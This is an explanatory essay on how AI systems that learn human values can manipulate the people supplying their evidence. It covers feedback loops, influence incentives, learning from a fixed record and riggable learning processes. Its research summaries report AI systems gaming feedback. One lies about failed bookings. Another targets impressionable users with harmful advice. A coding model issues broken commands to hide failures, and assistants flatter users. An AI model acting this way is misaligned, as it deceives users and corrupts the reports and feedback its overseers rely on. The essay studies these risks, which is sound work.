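# Learning human values from a fixed record: protection against preference manipulation and the cost of going out of date

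## How a system that learns human values can change its own evidence

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback, so that programmers do not have to write out the goal by hand. A weakness of this approach is that the system acts on the same people who supply its evidence, and they change, partly because of what it does. A system that keeps learning from them is therefore learning, to some extent, from its own effects.

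Researchers are interested in learning reward functions from people because writing human values down by hand tends to go badly. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and training pushes a system toward whatever scores highest. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes what usually happens when designers write the rule themselves. They start with a simple stand-in for what they want, the system finds an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well, the designers patch the rule, and the cycle repeats. For a goal like "give people good advice", it is hard to see where the patching would end.

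### An assistant that learns from approval

A company might run a chat assistant whose users can click thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which in this case gives a probability for every possible reply to a given message. The company wants a policy that produces replies people approve of, but it cannot ask a person to judge every reply generated in training. It therefore fits a second model, called a reward model, to judgements people have already made, and uses it to score the replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the policy toward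 higher scores.

Preference data often consist of comparisons between two replies. If r(A) is the score of reply A, the widely used Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person picks A over B at exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Equal scores give A an even chance, and a one-point lead gives it about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. However, people do not always choose what they would want on reflection, and Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy at best.

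OpenAI encountered this gap between approval and benefit in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The tests before launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Three days after the release, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI suspects that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the assistant develops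 over time. The episode is good evidence that people can approve of responses that don't benefit them. It isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed, and three days would have been a short time for that to happen.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company runs such an assistant for years. It records people's behaviour, such as their ratings, their clicks and the replies they keep, and infers from this record what they value. The assistant acts on that estimate with a great many people at once, which changes them a little. When the company records their behaviour again, the new record includes the effects of the assistant.

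Small experiments make it easy to believe that an AI system can change people, which is the step in the argument a sceptic would question. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then revise their own. They switched in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Snap judgements about faces are very different from values, so this is more an illustration than a proof that AI can change people's values.

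When a model influences the preference data it later learns from, the same evidence gets counted twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers treat this data as an independent source of truth although the model has already helped shape it. Users likewise treat the model as an outside opinion although it has learned from them. The paper includes a small formal model in which one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. Once (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the probability that their estimates settle on the truth is zero, however much fresh evidence comes in. With 100 people, a weight of just over one tenth in each direction is enough. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust less as a group grows, so large numbers alone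 do not guarantee this failure. Their formal model covers beliefs that have a right answer, which tastes and values may lack, but the same double counting occurs in both cases.

Preferences themselves enter the loop in the work of Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round of their model, an AI system offers a user several candidates, and the user is likelier to pick the ones that score well under his or her present preferences. The picks become training data for the next version. Then the preferences move:

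new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × the average of what the system now produces

where β, a number above 0 and at most 1, says how fast people adapt.

A system can shift its own training data even when people's preferences stay fixed. Suppose an assistant uses a frank manner and a flattering one equally often, and people who see one reply of each kind choose the flattering one 55% of the time. If the company draws replies in pairs and retrains the assistant on the chosen ones, the flattering share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, to 55% after two, and past 90% after 22. Once most of the replies people see are flattering, their preferences can drift too, raising the 55%. Wei and colleagues proved that when a system trains only on its users' choices, any option with a large enough head start takes over completely and people's preferences settle on it. Mixing enough fixed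 outside data into every round prevents this, and the loop then ends in the same place wherever it began. They assume a rule for how preferences drift, and how fast real people adapt is a separate empirical question.

### Two ways to score better

The drift in that loop is a by-product of retraining, which isn't aimed at changing anyone. The problem gets worse when training rewards a system for the approval it collects over a long period, because the system can then earn the same high score either by serving the preferences people have or by changing those preferences to ones that are easier to serve.

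*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by endlessly encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without worrying about it. Her satisfaction is real, so the assistant has succeeded by the measure it was trained on, but the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

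In another of their examples, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would score the first dose of conspiracy material at −100. Once converted, he would score each further dose at +100. The total is zero after two doses and positive from the third, so a system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time does best by converting him. The figures are invented, but a single loss followed by lasting gains is a fairly general pattern, and it means that the incentive to change a user's preferences can grow with the length of time over which the system adds up its score.

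The easier preference may be more predictable without being extreme. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses posts to get clicks. It can match posts to the user's interests, or it can show material that stirs strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to forecast. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of the same analysis, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, making the same point about social media. He said such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". The 2020 paper traces the incentive to two links. The posts have to affect the user's opinions, and the altered opinions have to affect the system's score. Designers can do little about the first link, but they can cut the second. For example, they can reward the system for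 the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not raise the score.

### Influence, incentive and manipulation

People often run these words together, and the remedies make little sense until they come apart.

Influence is any effect on a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare those preferences with how they would have developed had the system done nothing, rather than with the person's earlier preferences, because everyone's tastes change over the years anyway. By this definition, a good teacher influences a pupil, and a news service influences the readers it keeps well informed. Influence may be the whole purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot, so a design that ruled out all influence would rule these out too.

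A system has an influence incentive when, given its objective and situation, it would score better if people's preferences changed. Influence can also occur without this incentive. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed a training method that removes the incentive, but they note that the system may still shift preferences systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. A system may also have the incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data, its training stopped at mediocre behaviour, or it has no real power over anyone.

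Manipulation is a narrower, disputed idea. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find no consensus. Covertness seems the most useful of these for telling manipulation from persuasion, because people generally recognise an open attempt to persuade them and can push back, which is harder when the attempt is hidden. Harm is less decisive, since a well-meant nudge can look manipulative and still leave a person better off. Intent is awkward to apply to a machine. The paper ties it to whether one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, without claiming that the system has a mind.

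On this account, an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can learn manipulative ways of talking by imitating internet text, even if changing people's preferences does nothing to raise its score. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant part of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. That is a decent reason to focus on the incentive, which a designer can often identify from the training set-up, whereas people may still disagree about whether a given conversation was manipulative.

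### Learning before and during deployment

How much a system can influence its own evidence depends on when it learns. In the simplest version of the recipe above, people give their judgements, developers fit the reward model, and the policy trains against it, all before the assistant is released to the public. Nothing the assistant does to its users can alter the scores that shaped it. Armstrong and colleagues contrast this with a system that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. Such a system has an incentive to influence the people giving feedback, because their feedback determines how it scores itself.

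Companies now run something close to this continuous arrangement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. The method seems to work, since in a trial dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the model's edits remained in users' code slightly more often.

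The same team also reports two exploits. It had been discarding every example in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures never counted against it. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions when it should have made risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Both exploits are closely related to the problem here, although they corrupted the evidence as it was collected and did not change what programmers wanted. Jackson and colleagues reply that real users are hard to fool for long, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. This is fair for failures that users notice, but a user whose own standards have shifted would see no failure to report.

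Learning during use has an advantage over learning beforehand because it can keep up with changing preferences. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains a model on its conversations with users. When the preference behind those conversations changed, training quickly reversed the behaviour it had previously instilled.

The two arrangements also differ less than they seem to. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update before releasing it, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people who had been talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT. Each version is trained before its own release but after its predecessor's, so across the series the system still influences the evidence it learns from, only more slowly.

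### Closing the record

One proposal is to learn what people want only from a record of their behaviour that ends at a fixed date, before the system starts to act on them. The system's later actions then cannot change the evidence or the target it infers from that evidence.

Learning from a fixed record has two drawbacks. One is staleness, the error that grows as people, their situations and the system move away from what the record covers. The other is that the system misses legitimate preference change, meaning change that should guide the system because it did not come from manipulation or noise. If Alice thinks the matter over for a year, with no prompting from her assistant, and decides she would rather enjoy her food, a system that follows her old request will keep refusing to order it.

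## Evidence that AI systems change the people they learn from

Closing the record has drawbacks, so it matters how serious a problem it guards against. The worry is that training can teach a system to gain by influencing its users, and that contact with AI systems changes people enough to distort what later systems learn. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although most of it comes from simulated users. The evidence for the second is thinner, and its firmest measurements are of the words people use.

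### Early tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system, such as a recommender, starts to raise its score by making its users more predictable instead of predicting them better. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Many ordinary training methods adjust a system only on its present error and don't connect an action with its later effect on the score, so the incentive to change users stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a different training method could reveal this incentive even if the system was scored the same way.

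They built two environments simple enough that a learner that found the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a learner can accept a larger error now to make later guesses easier.

The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

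| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agent's objective counts only the current round, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to get more later, which its designers meant it not to do.

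Plain training passed both tests. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has already improved its surroundings scores well in the comparison, so it gets copied. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more likely. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could fail even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it usually cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and its estimates credited the current move with the effect of the previous one.

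As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under plain training in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one configuration.

It did not work well in their third environment, a toy news service where showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the predictions faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners had not found the incentive. The experiment shows that a designer cannot tell from the score alone whether a system will exploit its users'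 impressionability, because the training method also matters. It does not measure how impressionable real readers are, because the researchers built the drift into the environment.

### Language models trained on approval

Chatbots made the question more pressing, since they talk to people individually and companies can collect ratings from millions of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the Llama model toward replies with a thumbs up and away from those with a thumbs down. They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

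Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to report a successful booking. In therapy-like conversations it encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted support for them, and in political conversations it agreed with extreme opinions. In the remaining setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This setting comes closest to showing a model change the people it learns from, although Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic.

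They also tested a case in which harmful replies could win approval from only 2% of the therapy users, rather than from all of them. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and treated the rest properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity. A system can therefore score well on average across users while seriously harming a few of them.

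The defences had limited success. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in the booking one. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

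None of these experiments involved real people. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users who reward bad advice, and it would be odd if there were none. The experiments don't show how often commercial training, which uses many other reward signals, would produce a model that finds and exploits those users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the individual user with an audience. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the majority's favourites. One version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's written reasons. A separate model then checked messages on fresh material for false or harmful content. With the written reasons included,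 the percentage of messages it flagged changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Harmful encouragement in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

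Nine of the ten pairs rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, and Llama's rate fell on the same task. Deception probably wasn't always what won the audience over, either. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but it won barely more than 50% of its contests against the untrained version.

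El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. So training a model against a simulated audience can make it more persuasive to real people. El and Zou did not measure whether the false claims were what persuaded people, or whether anyone's preferences changed.

### What happened with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chat model partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can attach to the assistant's messages. About one message in a thousand receives one. The team fitted a reward model to a million past examples and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the Love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to the three resulting models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

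Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the higher one, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The model's tone became bubblier, and love reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. With the higher weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word to users who had shown no sign of leaving.

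A fixed record would not have prevented this, because the reward model had learned from reactions that users gave before the new model existed. The record would have contained the same link between hearts and farewells, and training would still have exploited it. A fixed record stops a system from changing the evidence, but the system can still exploit mistakes in how its designers interpret that evidence.

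OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, went wrong on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on its user trial in deciding to go ahead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, then withdrew the update.

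The company had used thumbs ratings twice, as a reward in training and as a measure in the trial before release. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both, so the trial was a poor check on the training. In its first statement, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, but it would also reward a model for changing people in lasting ways that make them easier to satisfy.

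People's preference for agreeable AI replies varies between datasets, so a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons between AI replies. For each set, it subtracted the share of cases in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the open website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. The replies were often equally agreeable, and people frequently favoured agreement where the user was right.

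The datasets behind this average differ widely, though. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin for the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether the record rewards flattery can thus depend on who gives the feedback and what the researchers ask of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that flattery can increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

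Users also seem to like some conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude.ai gave a thumbs up at above-average rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage such conversations. The paper allows that the high ratings might reflect a robust human wish to defer to others, and therefore a real preference, but the ratings alone don't show whether they do.

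### Would a shorter horizon be enough?

Influencing a user often increases a system's reward only later, so designers could try to stop the system from looking ahead. A myopic system, which maximizes only the reward for its current step, has no incentive to give up reward now to make the user easier to please later. This is an attractive alternative to a fixed record because the system could keep learning from people as they change.

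Carroll and colleagues explain why a shorter horizon helps. A system whose training covers five steps cannot learn a strategy that needs ten. A shorter horizon also leaves less time to make up the reward initially lost by influencing someone, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy material. They proved a general version of this point for a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly, where the system can trigger the change. Suppose the system judges each outcome by the preferences the person holds at the time. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to trigger the change.

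However, their clickbait example shows that shortening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence users. A misleading headline gets more engagement now, but the user becomes disillusioned and engages less with everything the system recommends later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. A system with a longer horizon counts that loss and avoids clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No single horizon removes every incentive, because a short one excludes the later losses from influencing users as well as the later gains.

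It is also hard to be sure that a system is myopic. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating even though its objective gave the future no weight. Most of the damage in the language-model experiments needed little foresight. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns, and when they tried up to ten, training became too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. Their results show that rewarding immediate approval is enough to teach deception. A short horizon seems worth having as an extra precaution, particularly against slow manipulation, but it is a weak substitute for protecting the evidence.

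### What people pick up from AI systems

The clearest large-scale evidence that chatbots change people concerns vocabulary. Words that ChatGPT used often, such as "delve", soon became more common in scientific writing, but authors may simply have been pasting in its text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech, using 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as unscripted conversation. They estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had never appeared, based on a combination of other words with similar histories of use.

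In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The increase was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one, the effect disappeared.

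Some of the change was temporary. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its expected level, at about the time people began to recognise it as a mark of machine-written text. Use of other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed high. People can apparently shed an influence once they notice it, but this does not protect them from influences that nobody notices.

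Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the researchers had assigned the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

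Language models may overuse certain words partly because of human feedback. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a Llama model before and after the training stage that includes such feedback, and found that the later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They then showed participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters, pairs of scientific abstracts that matched in length and content, one with more of the overused words. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. If training can amplify such a slight preference this much, small distortions in a preference record deserve attention.

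Together these studies suggest a loop in which raters' tastes shape a model's vocabulary and the model's vocabulary shapes other people's speech. They do not fully establish it, because they used different models and Juzek and Ward left "delve" out of their experiment. "Underscore", which Llama heavily overused, even became rarer in podcasts. Vocabulary is also easy to change, and picking up the word "meticulous" does not mean giving up a moral belief.

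Evidence on attitudes is harder to get. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two studies, people who talked to a flattering model rated its answers more highly and were more willing to come back for similar advice. More worryingly, the paper also reports that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent. Qiu and colleagues cite other experiments in which writing assistants, AI-powered search and chatbots changed people's opinions. These are all effects of particular encounters, but the feedback loop requires influence that persists and feeds back into the training data.

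### The search for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues looked for that whole loop. They first ran their formal model of mutual trust 15 times at each of several levels of trust. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, just below the threshold, the group's estimates moved toward the truth. When it was 1.1, the group became confident in a false value in every run.

They then tried a version in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions drawn from the Reddit forum Change My View, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round these simulated people consulted an authority and revised their opinions. The same model played the authority, whose only information was everyone's current opinions. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the scale. This illustrates how an adviser can reflect a group's opinions back to it as expertise. But the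 instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and one language model played every part, so the result gives little idea of how strong the effect would be among real people.

The real-world test used WildChat, a log of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and two families of OpenAI models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. A set of messages counted as diverse if two concepts drawn at random from it tended to be far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion, which made up about 2.5% of the total.

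If a loop exists, this diversity should fall over time. The decline should also steepen whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one, since most other causes would act more smoothly. Results for the first prediction were mixed. Value-related diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. The second prediction held up better. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three version changes in the data, although alternative measures gave conflicting results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

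Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occur. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and OpenAI may never have trained on conversations from this site. What people type into a chatbot can also change while their values stay the same, because they may use a new model for different tasks. A company with its own chatbot could get much better evidence by randomly varying what users see and following them for months. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat the loop's effect on values as a plausible risk of unknown size.

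### How far earlier systems have already shaped the record

A cutoff does not remove the influence of older systems. Even if a company closes its record the day before it releases an assistant, the record still comes from people who have spent years using recommenders and earlier chatbots.

An earlier cutoff would avoid some of this influence. In the podcast evidence, ChatGPT's effect on speech begins after its release in November 2022, so a record that ends before then should be free of it. But recommender systems had been learning from their users' reactions for much longer, and how much they changed people is still disputed. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials in which recommenders strengthened echo chambers, other studies that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no firm conclusion. Nobody can therefore identify a date before which the record was free of AI influence,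 or estimate with any confidence how much AI systems affected it afterwards.

Using an even older record also removes the most useful evidence. Reward models depend on people's judgements of AI replies, which cannot be older than the AI systems that wrote the replies. A record from before chatbots would contain books, purchases, votes and conversations between people, which all reveal something about human values, but no opinions on whether an assistant's answer was too flattering.

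Suppose people are evenly split between two styles of answer, until earlier assistants shift a tenth of them to pick one style 63% of the time. The record as a whole then shows a 51.3% preference for that style, and under the Bradley–Terry model its score is only about 0.05 higher than the other's. Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4% preference, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.10, and they think that preferences of this size, repeated over a great deal of training, produced the overused words. If they are right, a shift too small for any survey to detect could still clearly change the next model's behaviour.

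In one respect, inherited influence of this kind is less dangerous than an influence incentive. The evidence is already recorded, so the new system cannot increase the influence and gains nothing by trying. The resulting error in the record is fixed, and researchers can look for it by comparing data from different dates or groups of raters. This protection lasts only while the cutoff date stays the same. A company that moves it forward with every release brings back the slow feedback loop in which each version influences the evidence the next one learns from.

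## Conditions under which an agent cannot steer what it learns

A fixed cutoff date is only one way to protect the evidence. A learning process is protected if nothing the system does can change the goal it ends up with. Some processes that keep taking in evidence after deployment meet this condition, and others fail it badly.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the conflict behind the failures. An agent that will receive new values later still acts on its current ones, so it has a motive to manipulate how the later ones are selected. In a 2020 paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function while pursuing it, Armstrong and colleagues worked out when an agent can do this.

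### Defining a learning process

In their framework, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The whole sequence is its history, h, and a reward function R gives every complete history a score. A learning process is a rule that gives, for each complete history, the probability that each candidate reward function is the right one:

P(R | h)

The definition does not require the rule to be sensible. It covers both careful statistical inference from people's choices and adopting whatever goal the agent finds written on a slip of paper.

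The agent starts out unsure which environment it is in, and it has a prior, meaning a probability for each possibility. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected score:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

where the sums run over all histories and all candidate reward functions. The agent can raise this total through R(h), which is how designers want it to earn its score, or through P(R | h), which changes the goal itself.

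### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child's only decision is which parent to ask, and the child then adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1. The learning rule never changes, but whether the child can exploit it depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

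Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother then leads to a score of 10 and asking the father to a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child has learned nothing, and has simply picked a career by picking a parent. Such a process is riggable. To define this exactly, let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities P(R | h). A process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m onwards,

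Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) × e(h) is the same for every policy π

and riggable otherwise. In this case the sum is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if the child asks the father.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent will say "banker" half the time, so the sum is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable. But in the half of possible worlds where the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.

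If the child is instead sure that the parents agree, with even odds on which career they favour, the answer is a fact about the world that was there before the child asked. The process is then uninfluenceable. Formally, some rule P(R | μ) gives the right reward function for each environment μ, and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

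No such rule exists when all four combinations are equally likely. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B, whatever the father would have said. So R_B must be the right goal in the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But if the child asks the father in that same world, he says "doctor" and the child becomes certain of R_D, so that world would need two different right goals.

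A small change can turn a harmless process into one the agent can rig. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. This is harmless if the bot can only ask for the password. But once it can write freely to users, it can earn more reward by telling them the password while nominally asking for it.

### What each property guarantees

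Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after an observation must equal the belief one holds before it. An agent's choice of which evidence to collect therefore can't change what it expects to believe on average.

Unriggability is enough to stop an optimal agent from sacrificing reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues use this term for following one policy when another would have guaranteed a higher score under every goal the agent might have learned. Under a riggable process, an optimal agent may do this. Suppose asking the mother loses the child an extra point under both reward functions. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father, even though asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker and the doctor reward functions.

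They also proved that every riggable process is close to this failure. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions produces an agent that sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the structure of the process, including its weighted averages, and swaps in different goals for the ones it chooses between. Suppose that asking the mother leads to goal X and asking the father leads to goal Y. The proof assigns scores like these:

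| Scored by | After asking the mother | After asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Goal X | 1 | 2 |
| Goal Y | −1 | 0 |

The agent asks the mother, even though asking the father would score one point higher by either goal. It does so because asking the mother leads it to learn goal X, by which it scores 1, while asking the father would lead it to learn goal Y, by which it would score 0. A riggable agent can still behave well if its candidate goals happen to be harmless, but the learning process itself offers no protection.

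Unriggability is not enough, however. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it takes. Its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it plays white but gets its reward if black wins. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Unriggability constrains only the average goal, so the agent can attach each goal to the wrong situation without changing that average.

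A partial converse also holds, though it looks puzzling next to the chess example. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same odds for every observation and the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal in both. A later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, explains this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same odds as with two independent parents, but now a single fact, the ghost's opinion, determines the answer whichever parent the child asks.

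The equivalence covers only what the agent can observe. Armstrong and colleagues prove it by allowing environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent makes the swap. There is then no settled fact about which side the agent was going to play, so the swap doesn't reverse anything. With an ordinary coin there is such a fact, and the equivalence is no reason to accept the agent's behaviour.

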